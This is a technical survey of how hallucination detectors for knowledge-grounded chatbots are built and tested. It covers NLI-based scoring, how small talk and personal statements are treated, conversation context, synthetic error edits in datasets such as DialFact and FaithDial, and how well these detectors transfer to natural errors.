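A chatbot's reply often contains more than facts. In one test example, the knowledge passage states that American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes or drop scones, and the reply is "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". The dataset labels this reply as supported. A classifier that correctly applied the definition of entailment would label it unsupported, because the passage does not establish that the speaker loves pancakes.

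In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) use a reply about pancakes to show that entailment and faithfulness are different tasks. Annotators often disregard the parts of a turn that express a feeling, hedge or keep the conversation going, but an entailment classifier has learned to require that every part of the hypothesis follow from the premise.

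### Training a classifier to ignore small talk

Steen and colleagues started with a version of the language model DeBERTa-large that already had training on five NLI datasets, and made three changes.

The first was to pad the training data with phrases that a chatbot might use, such as "Here is what I know:", "I am not sure, but" and "I love that!". They wrote ten such phrases, put a randomly chosen one in front of each hypothesis in ANLI, and kept the label. A contradiction about melee weapons is still a contradiction when it begins with "I love that!", so the classifier should learn that these phrases don't affect the label. They then trained it on all 162,865 padded pairs together with the originals.

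The second change was to define the score as the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability. HallDetect later used the same subtraction for individual claims.

The third change was to leave dropout on while running the classifier. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and developers normally use it only in training. Steen and colleagues ran the classifier 15 times on each pair and averaged the results, which is similar to averaging the results of several slightly different classifiers.

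They tested the result on three sets of dialogue responses from the TRUE benchmark. These were an early version of BEGIN, the set behind the question-based metric Q² (the source of the pancake reply), and DialFact. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) paired conversational claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC before and after the changes, and the effect of each change alone.

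| Test set | Original classifier | Subtraction alone | Averaging alone | Padding alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialFact | 0.818 | +0.091 | +0.013 | +0.033 | 0.925 |
| Q² set | 0.798 | +0.065 | 0.000 | +0.042 | 0.894 |
| BEGIN, early version | 0.804 | −0.011 | +0.006 | −0.010 | 0.793 |

The subtraction helped most, although only the padding was aimed specifically at small talk. The gains from the three changes also overlap. With the other two changes in place, padding raised AUROC from 0.863 to 0.894 on the Q² set and from 0.912 to 0.925 on DialFact.

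The choice of phrases seems to matter little. Steen and colleagues retrained the classifier ten times with five randomly chosen phrases, and its AUROC on the Q² set stayed between 0.881 and 0.892. However, they had picked the original ten phrases after looking at the unmodified classifier's errors. If those errors came from the same test sets, the gains on new conversations may be smaller.

The method also takes little compute. The next table compares it with the strongest detectors from TRUE, including a T5 model more than thirty times its size.

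| Detector | Parameters | Model runs per response | DialFact | Q² set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steen and colleagues, all three changes | 350 million | 15 | 0.925 | 0.894 |
| The same without averaging | 350 million | 1 | 0.918 | 0.888 |
| T5 trained on ANLI | 11 billion | 1 | 0.777 | 0.727 |
| SummaC | 355 million | Source sentences × response sentences | 0.841 | 0.774 |
| Q² | 930 million in three models | Number of questions × (question length + 2) | 0.861 | 0.809 |

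For most purposes the version without averaging looks like the better deal, since the other 14 runs add less than 0.01 on either set.

### Why contradiction is a better sign

A low entailment probability can mean that a reply is wrong, or only that it contains something the passage doesn't cover. A high contradiction probability is less ambiguous. Invented probabilities for three replies to the museum passage illustrate the difference.

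| Reply | Facts supported? | Entailment | Contradiction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love old museums! This one opened in 1932." | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| "The museum opened in 1998." | No | 0.05 | 0.92 | −0.87 |
| "The museum opened in 1932 with a show of Dutch paintings." | No | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

By entailment alone, the chatty but accurate reply is the most suspicious of the three. The subtraction moves the contradicted reply far below it.

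Steen and colleagues found this pattern in real scores. The original classifier gave about 2,700 supported texts an entailment probability near zero, and it classified almost all of them as neutral. Nearly all the texts it classified as contradictions were unfaithful.

But the subtraction does not help with the Dutch paintings, which are as neutral as the love of old museums. Its value therefore depends on how many hallucinations contradict the passage. *BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) reports label counts for what appears, from its size, to be the same part of DialFact that Steen and colleagues used. Of its 5,349 unsupported claims, 3,363 (63%) contradict the evidence, which favours the subtraction. It would help less with a chatbot that mostly embellishes its source and rarely contradicts it.

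### The pronoun "I"

To check whether personal statements were the problem, Steen and colleagues measured how the pronoun "I" correlated with the human labels and with each detector's scores. They used Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that responses with "I" tend to get lower faithfulness scores.

| | Q² set | DialFact | BEGIN, early version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | −0.03 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
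| T5 trained on ANLI | −0.40 | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| Original classifier | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| After all three changes | −0.19 | 0.04 | −0.19 |

On the Q² set, the pronoun is almost unrelated to whether people considered a response supported, yet both unmodified classifiers gave responses containing it much lower scores. The changes removed less than half of this penalty. On DialFact, the penalty was small before the changes and disappeared after them.

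BEGIN is the exception, since its human annotators also labelled responses containing "I" as faithful less often. Steen and colleagues attribute this to the two chatbots that wrote the responses, GPT2 and T5. The early version of BEGIN doesn't record which chatbot wrote each response, so they examined the same two chatbots in the later version. GPT2 used "I" more often (τ = 0.18) and was less often faithful (τ = −0.25), even in responses without the pronoun. A classifier that penalises "I" would therefore score somewhat higher by recognising GPT2's style. Removing the penalty also removes this advantage, which could hide a real improvement.

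Authorship probably explains only part of the pattern. If it were the only link between the pronoun and the labels, their correlation would be roughly the product of the two figures, 0.18 × −0.25, or about −0.05, but the observed value is −0.35. The chatbots may have differed more in the early version, but annotators may also have treated personal statements as unsupported. Steen and colleagues found nothing in the guidelines to explain the correlation, but in the final version of BEGIN, the "not attributable" label explicitly covers personal stories and opinions. If the early annotators applied a similar standard, the small drop in AUROC partly reflects a disagreement about what a hallucination is.

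A classifier trained on BEGIN-Adversarial could learn the same preference, because Dziri and colleagues kept replies with "I" out of its supported examples.

### Is an invented personal statement a hallucination?

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) take the strict view in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, counting opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinations if the passage doesn't support them. *FaithDial* (2022), a dataset of rewritten Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, has a similar rule that lets the human seeker be subjective but requires the bot to rely only on the knowledge it receives. The argument for this rule is that a chatbot has no personal experiences or preferences, and invented ones don't help a user who came for information.

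The rule has a large effect on measured hallucination rates. Two linguists working with Dziri and Milton judged 62% of a sample of human wizards' replies to be at least partly hallucinated. The most common kind of hallucination, at 50.9%, was what they called disclosure (opinions, thoughts, feelings and experiences). If disclosure were exempt and these replies contained no other unsupported claims, the rate would fall to about 30%. Disclosure made up a larger share of the hallucinations in CMU-DoG (56.2%) and TopicalChat (61.5%).

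The pancake label reflects the lenient view, and so does recent work on emotional support. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots that comfort a simulated user and can look up facts such as the weather or nearby places. Its detector, a prompted language model, ignores general emotional support and commonsense remarks, and checks only whether factual details come from the user or a tool. On 150 responses labelled by people, 89% of its hallucination flags were correct. A strict detector would be of little use here because most of what a chatbot says to comfort someone isn't supported by any source.

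If such statements are exempt, the hallucination rate depends on whether responses with no factual content are counted. Without tools, the chatbot Qwen3-Next-80B hallucinated in 42% of its responses on average, but in 62% of those that contained any factual content. The second figure is more useful for comparing it with a chatbot that talks mainly about facts.

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, told annotators to ignore an opinion if the reply also used information from the passage, but to mark a reply containing only opinion as hallucinated. This compromise can produce odd results. In their example, the passage explains that three consecutive strikes in bowling are called a turkey. "Yea it is pretty hard" counts as a hallucination by itself but is acceptable next to a correct statement about turkeys. A detector that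 scores each claim separately can't follow this rule, because it would give the opinion the same score in both replies.

The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test has 100 replies, of which 60 contain only supported facts, 20 add an opinion to a supported fact, and 20 contain an unsupported or false fact. Detectors X and Y both catch 16 of the 20 replies with unsupported or false facts and wrongly flag 6 of the 60 fully supported replies, but X flags 18 of the 20 replies with opinions and Y flags 2.

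| | X: precision | X: balanced accuracy | Y: precision | Y: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions count as hallucinations | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Opinions are exempt | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

X is clearly better under the strict rule and clearly worse under the lenient one, although neither detector has changed.

When a chatbot answers questions about a source, it is sensible to allow expressions of feeling but flag claims of personal experience. "I love old museums" is unlikely to mislead anyone about the museum. "I visited last summer and the queue was short" describes events that never happened, and a user might plan a day around them. None of the ten padding phrases describes an event, so the results of Steen and colleagues don't justify letting claims of invented experience through.

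### Cutting out the small talk

Another approach removes small talk before the check and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue* (Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos, 2023) describes a system that splits a reply into sentences and keeps only the one most similar to the evidence. On DialFact, this raised a fact-checking model's three-label accuracy from 57.8% to 59.7%. One reply wrongly described accounting as "the reading and listening of medical information" and added in a second sentence that it seemed like serious stuff. The model detected the contradiction only after the system removed the second sentence.

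However, this filter is risky for hallucination detection, because the sentences least like the passage include many unsupported additions as well as small talk. If a reply reads "The museum opened in 1932. Its first show was of Dutch paintings" and the second sentence is invented, the filter would probably keep the first and discard the second.

The filter also doesn't help with facts that a reply only implies. In one DialFact example, a speaker asks whether the other has tried trampolining "or any other FIG disciplines", which implies that trampolining is a discipline of the international gymnastics federation (FIG). Annotators labelled the claim as supported. Chamoun and colleagues' model classified it as "not enough information" with or without the filter, whereas models trained on dialogue classified it correctly.

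### Replies that need the conversation

Some replies contain small talk that a classifier should ignore, and others leave out information that it needs. *Schema-Guided Semantic Accuracy* (Chen, Lin and Byrne, 2023) studies booking assistants, which have to put instructions such as "inform (name = Queens)" into words. The paper's metric turns the instruction into a sentence, "The name of the hair stylist is Queens", and tests whether the assistant's utterance entails it.

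For the utterance "What about Queens?", the classifier predicted neutral with a probability of 0.9. This is reasonable, because Queens could be a restaurant or part of New York. When Chen and colleagues added the user's previous turn, "I want to book a hair cut", and the description "the name of the hair stylist" to the premise, the classifier predicted entailment with a probability of 0.7.

The metric adds this context only when the utterance fails alone. The second attempt can therefore only turn failures into passes, which removes false alarms but risks accepting more errors. The added description also contains most of the words of the hypothesis, which could lead a classifier that relies on shared words to predict entailment. Still, the verdicts agreed with human judgments on 90% of 400 examples. These examples excluded the roughly 3% of cases where the metric had failed a preliminary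 check on a human-written utterance. In a sample of 25 excluded cases, agreement was 76%.

This metric uses the utterance as the premise, whereas hallucination detection usually uses it as the hypothesis. It tests whether the assistant conveyed what it should have, so an utterance that also invented an address for Queens could still pass.

### Adding history or rewriting the reply

When the passage is the premise, a developer can supply the missing context by adding earlier turns or by rewriting the reply to make sense on its own. Park and Zubiaga tested both methods on DialFact, where 42% of claims contain a pronoun. Their entailment classifier has the same kind of architecture and training data as the one Steen and colleagues started with. They gave it the correct evidence as the premise and put any earlier turns before the reply in the hypothesis.

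| Earlier turns added | F1, supported | F1, contradicted | F1, not enough information | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 80.4% | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 76.8% | 61.4% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 74.5% | 61.1% | 61.7% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 73.9% | 60.6% | 61.7% |

Adding four or more turns of dialogue history to the hypothesis made the classifier better at recognising supported claims and worse at recognising contradicted ones. Overall, it did best with no history. One likely reason is that a wrong date takes up less of a long hypothesis than of a short one. Putting the turns in the premise would avoid that problem, but then a user's mistake, such as saying the museum opened in 1940, could count as evidence.

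Language models used as judges don't reliably benefit from conversation history either. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested several of them with the previous exchange included alongside the one to check. Qwen-3-32B got its best precision and F1 with the extra context, but most of the others did slightly worse.

Park and Zubiaga's results for rewriting come from the set-up with two earlier turns.

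| Version of the reply | F1, supported | F1, contradicted | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.1% | 76.8% | 61.1% |
| Pronouns replaced | 47.6% | 76.2% | 61.9% |
| Pronouns replaced only if the rewrite passes a check | 50.6% | 76.1% | 62.9% |
| Whole reply rewritten by a language model | 42.8% | 67.6% | 56.9% |

A pronoun replacement turns "He was born in Tupelo Mississippi" into "Elvis was born in Tupelo Mississippi". The same entailment classifier then checks whether the rewrite and the original reply, read with its context, entail each other. The check accepted 47% of the rewrites, and the original reply was kept for the rest. Checked replacements with no dialogue history added gave the study's best result, a macro F1 of 64.8%. Without the check, replacing pronouns did not help in that set-up (63.4%, against 63.6% with no replacements).

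Letting a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, rewrite the whole reply hurt detection the most, especially for contradicted claims. The model was told to preserve every fact, but it sometimes left pronouns unresolved. Park and Zubiaga believe that its paraphrases also blurred the details that revealed contradictions. A stronger current model might do better. The check accepted fewer than 1% of these rewrites, but that figure overstates the damage, because the check also rejected a reply about *The Walking Dead* in which only the capital letters had changed.

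Chamoun and colleagues had earlier found that automatic pronoun replacement helped a system to find evidence but not to judge claims against it. The system retrieved 67% of relevant Wikipedia articles, up from 57%. When it was given the correct evidence, accuracy was almost unchanged (58.6% against 58.7%), partly because the software sometimes linked a pronoun to the wrong person or thing. Converting replies to formal English reduced accuracy to 55.8%. In one case it changed a claim that brown hair is "the thinnest" to say that it is "thin". The evidence contradicts the first claim but not the second, so the rewrite removed the error that the system was meant to detect.

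### Correct replies that look unsupported

In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a detector cannot see the conversation history. They edited 1,080 examples from FaithDial so that the right reply depends on something the user said earlier. In one example, the user has a sister who is a baker in France and asks where else she could work. The passage mentions France's 34,000 bakeries and Germany's 10,000, and a good reply suggests Germany.

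FaithDial includes a hallucination detector, a classifier that compares the response only with the passage. It flagged 0.4% of the human-written replies in the original data but 16.0% of the correct replies in CHARP. On the same CHARP examples, it flagged 0.6% of the replies by GODEL-base, a chatbot trained on FaithDial, although human judges considered only 13% of that chatbot's replies correct.

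The detector was right not to flag many of GODEL-base's replies. About two-thirds copied or lightly reworded the passage, including a fact that had nothing to do with the question. These replies are unhelpful, but the passage supports them, so they aren't hallucinations. Another 7% combined parts of the passage into something wrong or contradictory. Those are hallucinations, and the detector must have missed most of them, because it flagged only 0.6% of all replies.

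The 16% of correct replies that the detector flagged are the more serious problem for a developer, because a chatbot that responds to what its user says will write more replies of that kind. A detector like this one gives better scores to chatbots that ignore what the user says. In another test, Ghaddar and colleagues removed the whole conversation from the chatbot's input, and the detector reported a hallucination rate of 0%.

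A judge that reads the conversation can avoid these false alarms. GPT-4-turbo received the history and classified the replies of a fine-tuned Llama-2 model, using the same error types as the human judges. Its agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was 0.88 on the examples that depend on history and 0.89 on versions with a self-contained question. But it tended to confuse wrongly combined facts with more severe hallucinations.

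CHARP also suggests a way to limit the risk of treating the history as evidence. A detector could accept the user's word on personal circumstances, such as where the sister lives, because the user is the best available source on them. It could require support from the passage for everything else, such as when the museum opened. *TEA-Bench* similarly accepts personal details from the user. The detector would first have to tell the two kinds of claim apart, and an entailment classifier's three labels don't make that distinction.

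## Altered responses as tests and as training data

Ghaddar and colleagues made CHARP by editing existing conversations. Researchers can also edit the responses. They take a response that the knowledge passage supports, make it wrong by changing a few words, and compare a detector's scores for the two versions. Both versions have the same topic and style and nearly the same length, so any difference in score comes from the edit. Researchers can also train a detector on these pairs, and software can produce thousands of them without anyone labelling them.

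### Edits that change the facts and edits that don't

The table applies the common edits to Response C, "The museum opened in 1932."

| Edit | Result | Supported? | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The museum opened in 1932. | Yes | 1.00 |
| Entity swap | The library opened in 1932. | No | 0.80 |
| Number change | The museum opened in 1951. | No | 0.80 |
| Role swap | The museum opened in 1998. | No | 1.00 |
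| Antonym | The museum closed in 1932. | No | 1.00 |
| Negation | The museum did not open in 1932. | No | 0.57 |
| Rewording | The museum first welcomed visitors in 1932. | Yes | 0.57 |

The role swap gives the opening the date of the repairs. Doing the same to both dates in a longer response produces Response B.

A detector passes the test if it scores the original as better supported than the altered version. A detector that only counts shared words would still pass on the entity swap, the number change and the negation, because all three introduce words that the passage lacks. The role swap and this antonym can expose such a detector because they use only the passage's own words.

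Rewording a response tests for the opposite error. The meaning stays the same, so the score should stay high. The negated and reworded responses make a useful pair because they have the same overlap but opposite labels.

Park and Zubiaga tested very mild rewording on DialFact by expanding contractions, restoring missing punctuation and correcting capital letters. Their entailment classifier's macro F1 changed by at most 0.13 points. This suggests that careless typing has little effect on the score, but it is weak evidence about paraphrase because these edits leave the vocabulary almost unchanged. Verdicts on individual replies may also have changed in both directions, with their effects on F1 cancelling out.

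### DialFact

To build DialFact, Gupta and colleagues started from Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and made about half of the claims automatically, using four methods.

| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Negation | 42 rules add words such as "not" to the wizard's reply |
| Substitution | Software replaces a name with another from the conversation, the wizard's articles or a list of similar names, or replaces an adjective with its antonym |
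| Mask and fill | Software hides the words most likely to decide the label, and T5 fills the gaps using the wrong evidence or none |
| Generation | The chatbot Blenderbot writes a new reply from the wrong evidence or none |

They discarded near-duplicates and awkward sentences. For each conversation, they then kept the four claims about which four existing models were most uncertain.

Three people labelled each of these claims as supported, refuted or "not enough information". The labelling mattered because 39% of the generated claims in the test set turned out to be supported, although the methods mostly aim to produce claims that are refuted or lack enough information. One likely reason is that a model given a different Wikipedia sentence can write a different true claim. The new sentence supports that claim, but the sentence the wizard chose may not, so the correct label depends on the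 evidence paired with the claim.

Crowdworkers wrote the rest of the claims to fit a given label. In one conversation about Elvis Presley, the supported reply says he died on August 16, 1977 and pioneered rock and roll. The refuted reply changes the date to August 25, 1988 and the music to rap. Other workers gave each of these claims two more labels, and Gupta and colleagues dropped the 7% for which neither matched the intended label.

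DialFact has 22,245 claims. The 11,809 in its test set are split almost evenly between the three labels. Annotators agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for written claims and 0.58 for generated ones. Some claims, such as one calling Guns N' Roses the greatest rock band of all time, could be read as either opinions or factual claims.

Gupta and colleagues reserved DialFact for testing and built a separate training set, AugWow, without human labels:

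- 46,934 supported examples are wizards' own replies paired with the sentence they chose. A filter removed replies that shared few words with the evidence, since these were probably small talk.
- 38,895 refuted examples come from negation and substitution.
- 40,000 "not enough information" examples pair a reply with unrelated evidence, or have Blenderbot write from random evidence.

The supported labels are noisy, since a later, strict audit for *FaithDial* counted 71% of wizards' replies as hallucinated.

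Like BEGIN-Adversarial, AugWow should weaken the word-overlap shortcut in some ways and reinforce it in others. Its refuted examples keep most of the original words, which should weaken the shortcut, but the filter and the unrelated evidence both link low overlap with a lack of support, which should reinforce it.

The table gives accuracy on DialFact when the classifiers receive the correct evidence. FEVER and VitaminC are fact-checking datasets based on Wikipedia, and the colloquial set contains FEVER claims rewritten in a chatty style.

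| Training data | Generated claims, three labels | Written claims, three labels | All claims, supported or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue NLI | 50.9% | 34.8% | 48.1% |
| DECODE | 36.5% | 39.3% | 65.4% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 48.9% | 60.8% | 76.2% |
| Colloquial claims | 61.3% | 64.7% | 76.8% |
| Colloquial claims, then AugWow | 63.9% | 74.2% | 80.6% |

The last column is closest to hallucination detection. Two-thirds of the test claims are unsupported, so flagging every claim would score 67%. The classifiers trained on the two dialogue contradiction datasets score lower than that baseline, and the best classifier beats it by less than 14 points.

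Training on AugWow adds 2.6 points on generated claims and 9.5 on claims written by people. The larger gain is encouraging because people wrote those claims without using the automatic edits. But they made their errors on request, often by changing a date or a name, and their conversations come from the same collection as AugWow. The training therefore carries over to deliberate human errors, which may differ from a chatbot's accidental ones.

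Training on AugWow also compares well with newer general-purpose training. In 2021, a classifier trained on AugWow labelled 69.2% of all test claims correctly. In 2026, Park and Zubiaga's entailment classifier, a newer model not trained on AugWow, reached 62.7% when given the correct evidence and the same two turns of history.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a classifier could succeed without reading the evidence. They trained one on AugWow's claims alone, and it scored 33.2% on DialFact, no better than guessing. Any traces the edits leave in AugWow's wording therefore don't help on DialFact. AugWow may still have such traces, since the researchers don't report a test on AugWow itself. DialFact has a few of its own. For example, 95% of the occurrences of "only one" in its written claims are in refuted claims.

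Some errors fit the overlap shortcut. The evidence in one example describes biathlon as a combination of cross-country skiing and rifle shooting, and the reply calls the combined event "the cross country ski race". Three of the six models tested accepted this reply, but the AugWow classifier correctly rejected it. In another example, the reply correctly links the musician Dave Grohl to Them Crooked Vultures and adds that it was "not one of his best groups". The AugWow classifier labeled this reply refuted, perhaps because it learned to associate "not" with errors. However, three models without AugWow training made the same mistake.

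### Replacing and swapping names

Some chatbots receive their knowledge as short triples instead of a passage, for example (Charlie and the Chocolate Factory, written by, Roald Dahl). In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) trained a detector to mark incorrect names in such a chatbot's responses. They created the training errors either by replacing a name with another of the same type that appeared in neither the conversation nor the relevant triples, or by swapping the two names in a triple, which turned "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" into "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo".

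They then tested three versions of the detector on 500 GPT2 chatbot responses in which people had marked the hallucinated words. The chatbot generated these errors itself.

| Training errors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps only | 44.9% | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| Replacements only | 68.7% | 46.9% | 55.8% |
| Both | 83.1% | 61.0% | 70.4% |

Replacements probably work better than swaps because they resemble the chatbot's usual mistakes. In a separate sample of its responses, about 83% of the hallucinated ones contained only unsupported additions. The large benefit of adding swaps to the replacements is harder to explain. Perhaps a detector trained only on replacements learns to look for unfamiliar names, while the swaps force it to check how the names relate.

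In a second test, people checked 200 flagged responses from each of three chatbots and confirmed 95.5% to 97.5% of the flags. The detector had flagged only 19% to 29% of these chatbots' responses, so a high rate of hallucination doesn't by itself explain the high precision. This is the best evidence here that a detector trained on altered responses can find natural errors in dialogue, at least when the errors are wrong names.

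But the training wrongly treated human replies as error-free. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of the human replies in the collection mention names that neither the conversation nor the nearest triples support. The finished detector flagged only 5.2% of human replies. More distant triples may support some of those names, but the detector probably also learned to accept many unsupported names because so many of its supposedly clean examples contained them.

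*Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (Das, Saha and Srihari, 2023) divides these errors into eight types. If the right name is the film director Christopher Nolan, a chatbot might replace it with a similar name from outside the triples (Steven Spielberg), a dissimilar person (Joe Biden) or a related kind of entity (Warner Bros.). It might also misuse a name from the triples, such as *The Dark Knight Rises*, and this name can again be similar or dissimilar to the right one. In the remaining types, the chatbot repeats a name from earlier in the conversation or builds on an error already made there.

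People checked 800 responses by a GPT2 chatbot and found hallucinations in 21% to 37% of them, depending on the decoding method. Similar names from outside the triples, like Spielberg for Nolan, made up 40% to 52% of the hallucinations. Das and colleagues then created training and test data for each of eight types of hallucination by automatic replacement. The detector for similar outside names had an F1 of 74.8%, while the detectors for the other seven types scored between 87.1% and 91.3%. Because the most common type was the hardest to detect, a test with equal numbers of each type would overstate how well a detector works on the chatbot's own responses.

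Detectors trained on mixtures of these edits scored between 90% and 94% F1 on 500 responses that people had checked, but 300 of those responses came from the researchers' edits. If the other 200 had the same hallucination rate as the chatbot's responses overall, they contained only about 55 natural hallucinations. Das and colleagues don't report a separate score for those 200, so a detector could reach 90% F1 while missing many natural hallucinations.

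A classifier trained on MNLI had an F1 of 12.5% on the same 500 responses. It must have missed nearly all of the hallucinations, perhaps partly because it was not trained on premises made of triples.

### Responses that people corrected

*FaithDial* reverses the procedure and turns hallucinated responses into supported ones. Crowdworkers edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies in their sample of Wizard of Wikipedia. In one conversation, the wizard claimed to "absolutely love to surf". The edited reply explains that a bot can't surf and then gives a fact about surfers from the passage. Workers had to paraphrase the passage, and automatic checks stopped them from copying stretches of it. People judged 94.4% of a sample of 500 edited replies to be supported.

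The edits provide training data for a hallucination detector, which the paper calls a critic. The training set combines 14,000 hallucinated examples, all original wizard replies, with 20,000 supported examples, which are either edited replies or originals that needed no correction.

An unusual advantage of this data is that a classifier trained on it can't learn to treat copying as a sign of support. The original replies often copy long stretches of the passage, but the edited ones rarely do, even though both use a similar share of the passage's individual words. If anything, the classifier would learn that copying signals a lack of support.

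The table compares the critic with other classifiers on BEGIN and on FaithDial's own data. All use the language model RoBERTa-large. For the classifier trained on Das and colleagues' edits, the table shows the better of two versions.

| Training data | BEGIN | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue NLI | 59.8% | 30.9% |
| DECODE | 58.8% | 38.5% |
| MNLI | 61.1% | 81.6% |
| Name edits (Das and colleagues) | 55.1% | 71.4% |
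| FaithDial | 71.6% | 86.5% |

The row for name edits gives F1. *FaithDial*'s table labels the other figures accuracy, but its abstract describes the gap between 58.8 and 71.6 as a difference in F1, so small differences between rows mean little.

The classifier trained on MNLI comes within five points of the critic on FaithDial's own data, so many of the human edits must change the meaning in ways an ordinary entailment classifier can recognise. On both sets, the MNLI classifier also scores higher than the one trained on name edits, although Das and colleagues describe their models as generalising well. They point out that these sets contain other kinds of hallucination, which is a good reason not to train a general detector on wrong names alone.

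The critic clearly leads on BEGIN, but its score of 71.6% isn't high. If that figure is its accuracy on BEGIN's final version, labelling every response as hallucinated would score about the same or better.

Comparing the critic's flags with human judgments of the same chatbots reveals a more serious problem. The critic classified each chatbot's replies to the whole FaithDial test set, and people checked 200 replies per chatbot. CTRL is the chatbot design that Rashkin and colleagues steered toward faithful responses.

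| Chatbot | Training conversations | Hallucination rate, critic | Hallucination rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| CTRL | Wizard of Wikipedia | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| T5 | FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| CTRL | FaithDial | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| T5 with contrastive training | FaithDial | 1.4% | 19.9% |

Contrastive training pushes a model away from hallucinated replies. The critic caught at most about 7% of that chatbot's hallucinations, even if all its flags were correct.

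The likely explanation is that a chatbot trained on FaithDial writes in the style of the edited replies, with phrases such as "I am a bot", and the critic was trained on those same replies as examples of supported responses. The critic can therefore classify an unsupported claim as supported because the rest of the reply matches that style. This may also explain why FaithDial's detector flagged only 0.6% of GODEL-base's replies in CHARP, since that chatbot was also trained on FaithDial.

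The same problem can exaggerate an improvement. On CMU-DoG's film conversations, the critic flagged 95.5% of responses as hallucinated for a T5 chatbot trained on CMU-DoG and 21.8% for one trained on FaithDial, a drop of 74 points. People found a drop of only 20 points, from 68.4% to 48.4%. On TopicalChat, the drops were much closer, 36 points for the critic and 30 for people.

### Transfer to natural errors

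Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, divide test sets by how their errors arose. Natural errors arise in ordinary use, semi-natural ones arise when researchers make mistakes more likely (for example, by withholding the evidence), and synthetic ones are inserted on purpose. They warn that synthetic errors can carry traces of how researchers made them, so a classifier that scores well on them may not do as well on natural errors.

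Research outside dialogue shows how this happens. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) trained a model on sentences with randomly swapped words. The model did well on new sentences with the same kind of swap, but not on sentences where synonyms replaced the original words or on text that a model had generated. Synonyms keep the meaning intact, so the model had probably learned to treat any changed word as an error. A detector that does this would catch all five false versions of the museum response but also flag the correct rewording, so a test needs both false versions and correct rewordings.

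Artificial errors can also come in a different mix from real ones. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) compared artificial errors with those of real summarisation models. On one set of news summaries, 60% of the errors by the model BART were unsupported additions, and the artificial data didn't match this distribution. Detectors trained on the artificial errors did poorly on the real ones.

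More capable models still perform differently on artificial and real errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) used artificial word replacements and 147 real errors from published corrections to test GPT-5.4 and models trained for the task. It reports a substantial gap between the two sets of results, which it attributes partly to the background knowledge that real corrections require. In dialogue, *HalluDial* (2024) found that most language models were better at detecting hallucinations produced on purpose than spontaneous ones.

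Other evidence suggests that transfer can work. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) reports that detectors trained on artificial hallucinations also worked on other generators, error patterns and tasks. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on errors that a language model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers. The detector found all 20 naturally occurring hallucinations in a set of 1,161 reviews.

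It also had a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, it wrongly flagged about 252 of them, and only about 7% of its flags were correct. With only 20 genuine errors, its true recall could be as low as about 86%. The inserted errors therefore taught the detector to recognise genuine errors but not to avoid flagging correct reviews.

The natural errors in the dialogue tests above come from older chatbots, as they do in BEGIN. Current chatbots may make errors that these edits don't imitate. For example, a chatbot might say that the museum will reopen in May without mentioning that this depends on the grant. This response changes no name, number or role and contains no negation or antonym to detect, so a detector could score perfectly on every edit in the museum table and still accept it.

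## How test sets are labelled, and what their construction gives away

A test of a hallucination detector needs supported responses as well as hallucinated ones. The easiest source of supported responses is the original conversation, where a person replied with the knowledge passage in view, and some test sets treat these replies as correct. Dziri and colleagues checked this assumption in *On the Origin of Hallucinations*, where two linguists judged 62% of a sample of human wizards' replies to be at least partly hallucinated.

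### Human replies as a gold standard

The linguists read 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and judged that 19.7% were hallucinated throughout and another 42.3% mixed hallucinated and supported content. Crowdworkers then judged 4,000 replies from the same collection and rated 74.4% as wholly or partly hallucinated. Only the linguists judged the other two collections, where they rated 66.5% of CMU-DoG replies and 63.9% of TopicalChat replies as wholly or partly hallucinated.

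The annotators within each group agreed well. Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for the linguists and 0.75 for the crowdworkers. But the hallucination rates the two groups found differ by 12 points, more than the margin of error of about 7 points for a sample of 200. The crowdworkers probably applied a stricter standard. A high kappa shows that annotators in a group read the rules the same way, but another group could read them differently and produce different labels.

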